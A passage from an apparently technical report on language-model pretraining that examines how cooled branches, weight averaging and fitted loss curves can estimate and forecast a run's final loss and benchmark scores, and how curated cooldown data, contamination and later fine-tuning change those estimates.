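These errors are small compared with the 0.08 drop in the experiment above, but larger than the variation of about 0.001 between runs with different random seeds. The formula was also accurate enough to design schedules. Luo and colleagues searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss and found one that holds the learning rate constant, then lowers it almost to zero. A 400-million-weight model trained on this schedule did better than with cosine or tuned WSD schedules.

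The loss curve from a run's stable phase can't be used to fit the formula's B, C, b or c, because the learning rate is constant and every difference ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ is zero. A developer needs at least one run or branch in which the rate falls. The fit may then carry over to later checkpoints, because in the experiments with a single cut, the drop in loss depended little on how long the model had trained beforehand. If it does, a developer could estimate the cooled loss by subtracting a nearly fixed amount from the raw checkpoint's loss.

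The fit holds only for the recipe it came from. Its fitted parameters change with the batch size, and it assumes a steady stream of fresh data. Luo and colleagues also saw larger deviations from the fit in long runs and at high peak learning rates. Using the formula to forecast the loss at later token counts raises further problems of extrapolation.

### When to use a substitute and when to cool

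For an estimate every few days that takes little compute, a merged checkpoint is the best of these options. The developer can run any test on it, whereas the formula gives only a loss. Merging requires the weights of about ten checkpoints, without the optimizer's state. For a model with 8 billion 4-byte weights, that is about 320 gigabytes. The developer can try several spans from the same saved files and see whether the score still rises as the span grows.

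Estimates from weight averaging or a fitted formula are more trustworthy when a developer also cools a few real branches. Each time they cool a branch, they can average the main run's checkpoints up to the same token count and record the difference between the two models' scores on every test. If that difference is stable from one branch to the next, they can use it to correct the averaged models' scores in between. If a branch ends with a clearly higher loss than the formula predicts, its cooldown may have gone wrong, for example because it started just after a loss spike.

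A real cooldown is necessary early in training, when old checkpoints make the average worse, and when a skill is improving so fast that the average's lag matters. It is also necessary when the final cooldown will use different data, because averaging can only reflect text that the main run has already processed. Finally, it is necessary when a score is close to the level at which a developer would add safeguards, because an unknown error of a point or two could change the decision.

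The studies above provide little evidence about anything beyond loss and standard benchmarks. The main exception is a set of tool-use tests by Tian and colleagues, who gave the merged and cooled models the same fine-tuning and then measured how well each called outside software functions. The merged model averaged 69.96 and the cooled one 69.22, but on the five individual tests the merged model ranged from 1.3 points worse to 3.1 points better. None of these studies tested hazardous skills or long autonomous tasks. Small differences on single calls could become large over a long task, as with the multi-step mathematics problems discussed earlier.

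## Can a series of branches predict the score at the end of the run?

A developer who has cooled several copies of a run can fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the planned end. If the recipe stays the same, the forecast should be useful until the token count has about doubled, for example from the middle of the run to its end. Benchmark scores are much harder to forecast because they are noisier and follow no simple curve. None of the studies described so far has forecast a run's final benchmark score from its cooled branches.

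A branch closely matches a model whose training was planned from the start to be the branch's length. Branches from one run therefore lie on a single curve of loss against tokens, and the finished pretrained model lies further along it.

### Fitting a curve to cooled losses

Hu and colleagues fitted such a curve to their model of 36 million weights. They trained it for up to 320 tokens per weight and cooled copies along the way, with each cooldown adding 10% more tokens. They tried two formulas, in which C is the compute spent and L₀ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches:

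exponential: loss = L₀ + a × e^(−bC)

power law: loss = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

The power law fitted better. For a model of fixed size, compute (C) is proportional to the number of training tokens, so the same formula works with tokens in place of C. Even at 320 tokens per weight, 16 times the ratio recommended in the Chinchilla paper, the model still had room to improve.

They then fitted one formula to six models of 0.03 to 2 billion weights, each cooled from six checkpoints between 10 and 60 tokens per weight:

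loss = a / N^α + b / D^β + L₀

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, both in billions. For any one model, N is fixed, so a / N^α and L₀ add up to a constant floor and the formula becomes the power law above. If each cooldown added 10%, training each model size took about 81 tokens per weight with branches, compared with 231 for six separate runs.

Hu and colleagues repeated the fit on five collections of held-out text, measuring the loss per byte:

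| Held-out text | Data exponent β | L₀ | Best tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.34 | 0.17 | 195 |
| English how-to articles | 0.18 | 0.27 | 166 |
| Chinese how-to articles | 0.18 | 0.40 | 834 |
| Ultratext | 0.30 | 0.25 | 96 |
| Chinese (Yayi corpus) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 113 |
| Average of the five | 0.23 | 0.31 | 192 |

The last column gives the number of tokens per weight that would produce the lowest loss for a fixed budget of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The average of 192 is almost ten times the Chinchilla figure of 20. Hu and colleagues suggest the older experiments used an outdated training setup. They also estimate a ratio of 70 to 100 from the published loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models. They had to guess what those models' losses would have been after a mid-run cooldown, because Llama 2 used a cosine schedule.

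The figure of 192 tokens per weight is an extrapolation, since the six models stopped at about 60, and estimates from the five collections range from 96 to 834. The best ratio is hard to measure because the loss hardly depends on it. By the average fit, using the same budget at 20 tokens per weight instead of 192 would raise the loss by only about 0.007, or 1.4%. A fit can therefore forecast loss well and still be badly wrong about the best ratio.

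### A worked example

Suppose three branches end at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens, with cooled losses of 2.40, 2.30 and 2.22, and the main run will end at 8 trillion. The numbers are invented. The forecast takes four steps:

1. The loss improved by 0.10 over the first doubling and by 0.08 over the second.
2. On a power law, each doubling's improvement is a fixed fraction of the one before. Here the fraction is 0.8, so the exponent is about 0.32.
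3. The next improvement should be 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, which gives a loss of 2.156 at 8 trillion tokens.
4. All the improvements after the first branch add up to 0.10 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.50, so the floor is 1.90.

Three points determine the three unknowns exactly, so the curve passes through every point and none is left to test the fit. The table shows the effect of changing the middle loss by 0.01, less than half a percent.

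| Middle loss | Forecast at 8 trillion | At 16 trillion | At 32 trillion | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29 | 2.175 | 2.147 | 2.129 | 2.10 |
| 2.30 | 2.156 | 2.105 | 2.064 | 1.90 |
| 2.31 | 2.130 | 2.040 | 1.950 | None |

In the last row the two improvements are equal, so the formula predicts that the loss will keep falling by 0.09 with every doubling, indefinitely. The forecasts differ by 0.045 at 8 trillion tokens, 0.107 at 16 trillion and 0.179 at 32 trillion. The floor is too sensitive to be useful here.

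The choice of formula affects the prediction as much as the noise does. An exponential curve through the original three points gives 2.192 at 8 trillion tokens and a floor of 2.190, leaving almost nothing to gain from further training. Hu and colleagues' comparison of the two formulas is therefore important, although they made it on a very small model.

With L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the three cooled losses, the forecast one doubling ahead is:

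forecast = L₃ − (L₂ − L₃)² / (L₁ − L₂)

Near the values in the example, a small error in L₁ changes the forecast by 0.64 times as much, an error in L₂ by −2.24 times and an error in L₃ by 2.6 times. If the three losses have independent errors of the same size, the forecast's error is about 3.5 times as large. If all three share the same error, the forecast is off by that same amount, because the three factors add up to 1. Cooling every branch slightly too briefly therefore changes the forecast less than cooling only the last one too briefly. If the last branch ended at 2.23 instead of 2.22 because its cooldown was too short, the forecast would rise from 2.156 to 2.181. The LLM-jp-4 branches could have this problem, because their cooldowns took up a shrinking share of the run.

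A developer can reduce the error by taking the exponent from earlier, smaller runs. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.28, each doubling lowers the loss by 0.82 times as much as the one before, and the forecast is 2.154. Moving the middle loss by 0.01 in either direction moves this forecast by only about 0.008. The exponent doesn't have to be accurate, since values of 0.17 and 0.34, the extremes in Hu and colleagues' fits, give 2.149 and 2.157. This works only for forecasts one or two doublings ahead, because the effect of a wrong exponent grows with distance.

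With cooldowns of 10%, the three branches add only about 0.7 trillion tokens to an 8-trillion-token run, and the forecast is ready soon after the halfway point. With more branches, the developer could test the method on the run itself by fitting the curve without the latest branch, forecasting that branch's loss and comparing the forecast with the measured loss.

### How noisy are the measurements?

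For loss, the random part of the error seems to be small. Luo and colleagues put the variation between training runs with different random seeds at about 0.001, which would give the forecast in the example an error of about 0.0035. Cooldowns from one checkpoint should differ even less, since they share all their earlier training.

Two cooled models can have clearly different weights but almost equal losses. Dremov and colleagues found that changing the order of the data scatters the final weights. But a model has a huge number of steep directions, and the random extra losses along them add up to nearly the same total each time.

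Errors that affect only one branch are more serious. The loss spikes that Wen and colleagues describe can raise a branch's final loss by 0.01, which is the size of the error in the table above. A second cooldown from the same checkpoint would repeat the error, so a developer who doubts a branch should cool down a neighbouring checkpoint.

Benchmark scores vary much more. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models of 150 million to 13 billion weights, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They tested checkpoints on nine categories of tasks, with four solved examples for each question. In every category except machine translation, scores kept rising and falling from one checkpoint to the next throughout training.

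They measured the spread over the last 20% of checkpoints. For the 13-billion-weight model, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Category | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47.7 | 0.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50.7 | 2.9 |
| Linking names to entities | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| School and university exams | 54.7 | 2.1 |
| Question answering | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 26.1 | 0.5 |

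Part of this spread is real improvement during the last fifth of training, and separately cooled branches might be steadier than these checkpoints. If the branches were as noisy as the checkpoints, the factor of 3.5 would give a forecast error of about 2 points for the overall score and 10 points for multiple-choice questions, which would make the multiple-choice forecast useless for most purposes.

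The instability comes from individual questions. Nishida and colleagues plotted results for sample questions and found that many switched between right and wrong long after early training. Larger models were no steadier than small ones. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints helped. In one setting, it raised the overall score from 47.7 to 48.3 and cut its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4. Their explanation is that an averaged model scores about the same as the average of its checkpoints' scores, which varies less than any single score. This accounts for the smaller spread but not for the higher score, which is the usual gain from weight averaging.

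A developer can also average scores over several checkpoints. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, which studied whether a model learns faster if it first trains briefly on artificial sequences such as nested brackets. They tested each model every 1,000 steps, averaged the results from step 5,000 to step 10,000, and called a gain stable only if its average was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints.

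The control models indicate roughly how large a meaningless difference can be. They also started with 500 extra steps, but on ordinary text, and their average scores differed from those of models without the extra steps by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points at the three model sizes. Models that started with bracket sequences gained at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training data, and 1.6 points on average in those nine. Most of these results come from a single run of each kind, and checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the rule cannot detect a lucky run, although it protects against a lucky checkpoint. Cooled branches have the same limit because they all come from one main run.

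### Do rankings survive the cooldown?

Developers can often tell which of two recipes will do better by comparing raw checkpoints, without cooling them. The experiments in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, which used a model of 100 million weights and six peak learning rates, also show how often this goes wrong. For the 128 branches that finished, the table shows how many pairs of warmup lengths kept their order after the cooldown. It also shows how much higher the loss would be if a developer cooled only the best raw checkpoint instead of all of them, which the paper calls the regret.

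| Branch leaves main run at step | Pairs in the same order | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 0.0014 | 0.0047 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 0.0016 | 0.0088 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 0.0005 | 0.0028 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

In total, 202 of 223 pairs, or 91%, kept their order. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the reverse order, is about 0.81. The best warmup length changed only at the middle branch points and higher peak rates, and in those cases the cooldown favoured a longer warmup. The average regret is about the size of the variation between random seeds, and the team used only one seed, so some of the changes may be chance.

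All these comparisons are between runs with the same peak learning rate. Such runs have about the same extra loss, so the cooldown should mostly preserve their ranking. Runs with different peak rates have different amounts of extra loss, so their ranking can reverse, as it did for Run A and Run B in the river-valley example. A developer comparing peak rates or batch sizes should cool both runs before ranking them.

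The order can also change when one recipe produces noisier gradients. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 150 million weights for many passes over the same 75 million tokens. They looked for ways to alter the text on each pass so that the model would memorise less. These included replacing some input tokens with random ones, reversing the order of the text, and asking the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one (an offset target). They compared the methods at a constant learning rate, then cooled eight of the models to check the result.

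| Changes to the training text | Lowest loss before cooling | Lowest loss after cooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 4.000 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.841 | 3.826 |
| Half the text reversed | 3.910 | 3.912 |
| Offset targets | 3.870 | 3.870 |
| 15% random tokens, reversal | 3.887 | 3.884 |
| 15% random tokens, offset targets | 3.995 | 3.909 |
| Reversal, offset targets | 3.841 | 3.824 |
| 5% random tokens, reversal, offset targets | 3.805 | 3.792 |

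The order is nearly the same in both columns, with a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.97. The one exception is the combination of random tokens and offset targets, which moved from seventh place to sixth because its loss fell by 0.086, at least five times as much as any other recipe's. Chen and colleagues explain that the two changes interfere with each other during training and that the cooldown resolves the conflict. This also fits the river valley picture, in which noisier gradients leave more for a cooldown to recover. A constant correction for cooling would therefore have been wrong for this recipe. If a developer makes the data or the objective noisier partway through a run, a correction measured before the change may also be wrong afterwards.

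It may also be easier to predict which of two runs will have the lower loss than to predict the losses themselves. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* fits a formula for the loss of an uncooled model to the first 32,000 steps of training and uses it to choose warmup lengths for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. The chosen lengths had an average regret of 0.0023, against 0.0138 for a fixed warmup of about 1,000 steps. Fitting only the differences in loss between runs lowered the regret to 0.0016, since subtracting one loss from another cancels the floor. In a further test, the researchers fitted three runs up to step 50,000 and chose warmup lengths for runs of up to a million steps. At the two higher peak learning rates, their choices beat both a 1,000-step warmup and a 10% warmup at every run length tested. This test is evidence only about choosing between recipes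 for runs up to 20 times longer, since the paper doesn't compare the predicted losses at a million steps with the real ones.

### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

The validation loss is an average over many predictions, about 10 million tokens in the warmup experiments. A test with 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points at a score of 50%, even if the model doesn't change. Using the same questions for every branch removes part of this error from the comparison between branches, but the final score still depends on which questions the test includes.

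Loss and test scores are also only loosely related. When Chen and colleagues gave their eight models five multiple-choice tests, the model with the lowest loss had the second-highest average score, and the model with the highest average score had only the fourth-lowest loss. The rank correlation between lower loss and a higher average score was about 0.6. The models' losses differed clearly, from 4.000 to 3.792, but their scores of 41.0% to 43.3% were barely above the roughly 40% that random guessing would average. Early branches of a large run can show the same pattern on a difficult test, and their scores are then almost no help in judging how close the model is to improving.

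The curve that fits the loss doesn't fit a test score once the score starts to rise. Suppose three branches at successive doublings score 12%, 20% and 32%. The second improvement is 1.5 times the first, so the method from the worked example would give 50%, then 77%, then an impossible 118%. A common remedy is to convert each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. The three scores become −1.99, −1.39 and −0.75, which are almost evenly spaced, and continuing the line gives 47%, 62% and 75%. But the straight line is an assumption, and the score on a task that needs many correct steps in a row can stay near zero for several branches before it rises.

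Both kinds of forecast fail if the run changes after the last branch. Extrapolating a fitted curve assumes a steady supply of fresh text. When Chen and colleagues trained on repeated data, their unmodified model reached its lowest validation loss on the 16th pass, and its loss then rose for the rest of the 100 passes. A power law fitted to the first 16 passes would have forecast a continued fall. When they combined random tokens, reversal and offset targets, the lowest loss came on the 68th pass, so a change of recipe can also delay the point at which loss starts to rise. A frontier run is unlikely to repeat its data so many times, but it may repeat its best sources.

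Planned changes are more common. LLM-jp-4 changed its data mixture partway through, and many developers add curated data during the final cooldown, so a curve through earlier branches predicts the score the run would have reached without the change. The developer can still forecast the loss on ordinary web text, where such a change should matter less, but a forecast for mathematics or code needs at least one branch that includes the new data. A larger batch or a lower learning rate in the middle of the stable phase also requires at least one new branch, since branches cut before and after the change no longer lie on one curve.

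## How much does the cooldown's training data change the result?

Switching to curated data during a cooldown can raise a score by 15 points or more on the skills the data targets, while other scores barely change or fall. In a controlled 2024 comparison on a model with 2.4 billion weights, the switch raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 27.7 to 42.3. The score on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, rose only from 5.1 to 5.4. A branch's score therefore depends on its cooldown data as well as on the checkpoint it came from.

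### Plain and curated cooldowns

A plain cooldown uses the same mixture of text as the main run, so it estimates what the main run has learned so far. A curated cooldown replaces part of that mixture with carefully selected web pages, mathematics, code, or example questions with answers, so it estimates how well a product that a developer made from the main run could perform.

Finished models usually get a cooldown on curated data, often as part of mid-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as several phases resembling cooldowns, in which developers improve the data, change the learning-rate schedule and lengthen the context (the amount of text the model can process at once). Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining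 and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining but still some general text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), keeping well-chosen pretraining data in the mixture is essential for preserving a model's general abilities.

### The MiniCPM experiment

Hu and colleagues ran two cooldowns from the same stable-phase checkpoint of their 2.4-billion-weight model. One used only pretraining data. The other also used selected high-quality text and fine-tuning data, which included programming questions, school textbooks and school exercises. Both resulting models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens. The team repeated the comparison on a 1.2-billion-weight model, starting from the end of its stable phase and fine-tuning on 6 billion tokens.

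| Test | 2.4B, plain | 2.4B, curated | 2.4B, finished model | 1.2B, plain | 1.2B, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 40.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 49.1 |
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 41.5 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 41.5 | 46.8 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.6 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K | 27.7 | 42.3 | 53.8 | 34.2 | 31.8 |
| MATH | 5.1 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
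| HumanEval (programming) | 27.7 | 30.4 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 24.4 | 30.3 | 47.3 | 30.5 | 32.8 |

In the smaller model, GSM8K fell by 2.4 points while MATH rose by 2.6. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so chance alone could explain a fall of that size, but the smaller model clearly did not make the large gain that the bigger one did. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also checked whether more fine-tuning would have the same effect as curated data. When they doubled the fine-tuning of the plain 1.2-billion-weight model to 12 billion tokens, no score changed by more than 0.7 points.

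Hu and colleagues also published scores for the finished 2.4-billion-weight model, though they did not compare the branches with it. The curated branch had already reached the finished model's level on the two Chinese tests. It had closed a little over half the gap between the plain branch and the finished model on GSM8K, but only about an eighth on HumanEval. A curated branch can therefore estimate the finished model well on one skill and poorly on another. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues don't state how far the run had got when they copied the checkpoint, and the finished model may have had more fine-tuning.

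### Separating the data from the cooling

When a cooldown uses curated data, the change in score combines the effect of the falling learning rate with the effect of the new data. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), for example, reports that the GSM8K score rose from 6.7% to 23.5% in a final phase that emphasised mathematics, but that rise includes both effects.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open OLMo 2 models, partly separates the effect of the data from the effect of lowering the learning rate. The institute trained the 7-billion-weight model on a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion tokens but stopped at 4 trillion. By the cosine formula, the learning rate had by then fallen to between a tenth and a fifth of its peak, depending on the final rate the schedule aimed for. In the river-valley picture, most of the noise that a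 cooldown removes was already gone. The model's GSM8K score still rose from 24.1 to 67.5 after mid-training on 50 billion tokens, so most of that gain probably came from the data. A small part came from averaging the weights of three such runs.

| Model size (weights) | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Share of errors removed | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3 | 43.8 | 42% | 26.9 | 44.3 |
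| 7 billion | 24.1 | 67.5 | 57% | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| 13 billion | 37.3 | 75.1 | 60% | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 billion | 56.2 | 78.8 | 52% | 72.9 | 74.9 |

The largest model gained the fewest points on GSM8K, but mid-training removed around half of the errors at every size. Model size mattered much more in Meta's experiments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes cooldowns on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, which improved the 8-billion-weight model's results on the matching validation questions by 24.0% and 6.4%, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-weight model. Meta suggests that its largest model could learn the task from a few examples in the prompt and didn't need to train on similar ones. If so, a correction for curated data measured on a small model may be far too large for a frontier one.

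### Short cooldowns as tests of data

Developers also use short cooldowns to decide which data is worth adding. Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% of the text from the candidate dataset and 70% from the usual mixture. This took less compute than training a series of small models for every candidate dataset.

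The Allen Institute compared six curated mixtures for OLMo 2, each 50 billion tokens long, along with an ordinary sample of the pretraining mixture. It also tested small mathematics datasets in even shorter runs called microanneals, and found that datasets that helped on their own still helped when mixed with other sources. For its next models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute held back question-and-answer and chat data until the later stages of mid-training, partly because such data tends to affect test scores so strongly that it can obscure the effect of other sources. Ranking by test score favours data that resembles the test, so a developer also needs scores on tests the data wasn't built for.

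*Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) used cooldowns of six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens. About 10% of the text came from the target domain, such as medicine, and the rest was ordinary pretraining text. The researchers compared each result with a run that used only ordinary text, so the gain from cooling cancelled out. They then plotted the remaining gain against compute and extended the curve to larger budgets. The six runs for one domain total about 147 billion tokens. The Lucie team used much smaller tests, of 40 million and 5 billion tokens, to choose its final mixture.

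Liu and colleagues started such tests from a cooled branch. They cooled a copy of LLM-jp-4 halfway through the second phase of pretraining, then trained it further on 16 different combinations of eight datasets. Each test raised the learning rate back to its peak, held it there and cooled the model again, over 12,000 steps or about 100 billion tokens. They scored every model before and after supervised fine-tuning. They used four test suites both times, which gives 32 pairs of dataset and suite. The dataset's estimated effect kept its sign in 21 of them, where chance would give about 16. The collection of science and mathematics questions had by far the largest positive effect on the Swallow suite before fine-tuning and a slightly negative one afterwards. Many of the effects were small, so some reversals are noise, but short cooldowns seem much better at finding data that raises a base model's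 scores than data that improves the finished assistant.

### Agentic data

Mid-training increasingly includes agent traces, which are records of a model using tools to complete a task, for example by reading files, editing code and running tests. In January 2026, *daVinci-Dev* described this kind of training as promising for software engineering but underexplored. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA have since trained two copies of a model with 30 billion weights on 100 billion extra tokens, in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). One copy was trained on a mixture of code repositories, proposed code changes and build logs, plus some ordinary pretraining data. The other copy's mixture also included 10% agent traces. Both copies and the original model then had the same fine-tuning.

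| Test | No mid-training | Without agent traces | With agent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.9 | 57.1 | 59.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 22.9 | 18.5 | 25.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, average of six harnesses | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

The learning rate stayed constant during this training, so cooling can't explain the gains. The last row uses six harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools. Mid-training with traces added 3.8 points with the harness used for the first row and 19.0 points with the harness where the original model did worst. The traces came from more than ten harnesses, so much of the average gain may come from familiarity with how they work. A developer who tests a branch with only one harness could greatly misjudge how much mid-training will add.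 Each comparison is a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

They also found that curated data could greatly raise the base model's score on one test while improving the finished agent much less. The test asks a model to reconstruct a file from the history of edits to it. The original model got none right, and after 500 billion tokens of mid-training it got 26.8% right. Mid-training raised the fine-tuned model's SWE-bench Verified score only from 60.7 to 64.5. Most of the gain on the file test came from the edit histories in the training data. In separate runs of only 10 billion tokens, a mixture that was half edit histories reached 29.8%, against 1.3% without them.

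Small changes in how the data is prepared can matter as much as which data is used. Singhal and colleagues' model scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench Verified when they trained it to predict its tools' outputs as well as its own actions. In another test, mid-training at their highest learning rate cut the score on 500 MATH problems from 79.7 to 61.7, even though a fifth of the mixture was ordinary pretraining data. A branch trained on curated data can therefore understate a model's general abilities while improving the targeted ones.

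Short runs provide a good part of the gain from agent data. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that a small model's agentic performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of mid-training tokens. Much of the improvement came in the first 34 billion of 340 billion tokens. Each doubling of the tokens adds about the same amount, so a branch much shorter than the planned mid-training can still give a useful estimate.

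### How curated data can distort a score

Contamination, where the curated data contains the test's own questions or close copies of them, makes a score misleading. If a model would otherwise solve 30% of a test but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions from its cooldown data, it would score about 37%. The risk is greater in a cooldown than in the main run because curated collections contain many exam-style questions and the model trains on them shortly before the test.

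Developers usually keep test material out of the training data by removing text that overlaps with the tests. The Allen Institute filtered FLAN, a large collection of instruction data, by removing every document that shared at least 10% of its short word sequences with any test question. Singhal and colleagues checked all their sources against SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Such filters catch copies but can miss paraphrases and translations.

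Practice in the answer format also raises scores. A base model may know how to solve a problem but give its answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise, and a few thousand solved examples can teach it the expected form. If a test is meant to measure underlying ability, this practice makes the result more accurate. But if the model has learned only the patterns of that test, its score will overstate how well it does on similar problems elsewhere. Four of the Allen Institute's seven test mixtures included GSM8K's training questions, which differ from the test questions but share their style. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of its final cooldown so that the scores would show how well Llama 3 handled unfamiliar tasks.

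Contamination can also lower a score, as Marin found with its 32-billion-weight model. The team began a cooldown of about 1.07 trillion tokens, with 70% of the text from the main run's sources and 30% from curated ones. The cooled model did well on most tests, but on GSM8K it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that a cached copy of a mathematics collection included GSM8K's test questions. The leaked solutions lacked the calculator annotations that the standard prompt includes, so the model learned to assign those annotations very low probability. With a prompt that matched the leaked copies' style, its score looked much more reasonable.

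The team cooled the model again from the same checkpoint, with the same schedule and number of tokens. This time it replaced the contaminated mathematics data, added some Python code partway through, and improved how the software shuffled the text.

| Test | Contaminated cooldown | Repeated cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| MMLU | 72.9 | 74.7 |
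| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |

Because the team changed several things at once, the table can't show how much each change contributed, but it shows that two curated cooldowns from one checkpoint can differ by 14 points on a targeted test and by only about 2 on average. The repeat took another 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to a sixth of the finished model's training. A developer can catch such problems earlier by running each important test in at least two formats.

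Another safeguard is to set some tests aside. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute kept four benchmarks out of development decisions and didn't run them on the model before release. Each covered a broad ability that the training targeted, such as mathematics or code. A large gain on the development tests with little gain on the reserved ones would suggest that the curated data had mainly prepared the model for the development tests, rather than improving the broader abilities.

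### Running both kinds from one checkpoint

A developer who can afford it should run a plain and a curated branch from the same checkpoint, with the same schedule and number of tokens. Together with a raw checkpoint at the same token count, they separate the effects:

| Comparison | What explains the difference |
|---|---|
| Raw checkpoint and plain branch | Cooling |
| Plain branch and curated branch | New data |
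| Raw checkpoint and curated branch | Cooling and new data together |

Only the plain branches belong on the curve that forecasts the main run's loss. The curated branches give a better estimate of the product's performance on mathematics, code or tool use, if the curated data used later resembles what the developer uses now. It may not, because developers often improve their curated data while the main run continues. A developer who changes the curated mixture between two branches should also cool the later checkpoint with the old mixture. Otherwise, the measured improvement will reflect both a better model and better data.

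The main run should resume from the stable-phase checkpoint after a curated cooldown, even if the developer normally continues from cooled models to save compute. Hu and colleagues warn that mixing a small curated set into open-ended pretraining would repeat it many times and could harm the model. Every later branch would also inherit the curated data, so the developer could no longer estimate what the main run can do without it.

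Running both a plain and a curated branch doubles the compute used at a branch point, so the developer can rely on plain branches for routine tracking and add a curated one at a few points to measure the difference. The last of these points should come late in the run, because the gain from curated data can shrink as the model improves. Before deciding on safeguards for the finished product, the developer needs a curated branch with the planned post-training, since a plain branch can miss most of what the later data will add.

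## Does cooling help or hurt what fine-tuning achieves afterwards?

Cooling a checkpoint almost always improves the base model, but it can slightly weaken the assistant that a developer then makes from it. In the most direct comparison so far, models that had never been cooled scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher on average after supervised fine-tuning than the best of the cooled ones. On individual tests, the uncooled model scored anywhere from almost 7 points lower to 20 points higher than a cooled one. But Marin's developers found their model followed instructions better after a deeper cooldown. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the learning rate used for fine-tuning.

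Tests of dangerous skills often need a fine-tuned model, so a developer who fine-tunes only the better base model could underestimate what the checkpoint can do.

### Fine-tuning models that never cooled

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights on educational web pages. At each size, one run kept the peak learning rate of 0.0003 to the end, producing a raw checkpoint. The other six runs at each size cooled in the last quarter of the run, along a cosine, or in a straight line from the end of warmup, and each schedule ended once at zero and once at a tenth of the peak. The smaller models trained on 350 billion tokens. The paper gives 500 billion for the larger ones, though its step count and batch size imply about twice that.

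The team fine-tuned all the models on Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers. For each model, they tried learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001 and kept the version with the best score on AlpacaEval, which is the share of answers that a judge model prefers to a reference model's. They averaged that score with results on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

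They repeated the comparison with a mid-training stage on curated data, and with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. For each measure, the table shows the raw model's result minus the best result from any cooled model.

| Setting | Validation loss | Base model's tests | Tests after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
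| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The raw model was worse on both measures before fine-tuning and better afterwards in every row. A cooldown branch is most like the runs that cooled only in the last quarter. In the first two settings, the raw models beat those runs by 0.3 to 1.9 points after fine-tuning, depending on model size and final learning rate.

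The paper gives no error bars, and each entry comes from one pretraining run per schedule. AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA have only about 800 questions each, so a 1-point gap in one row could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for six wins out of six, each against the best of several cooled models.

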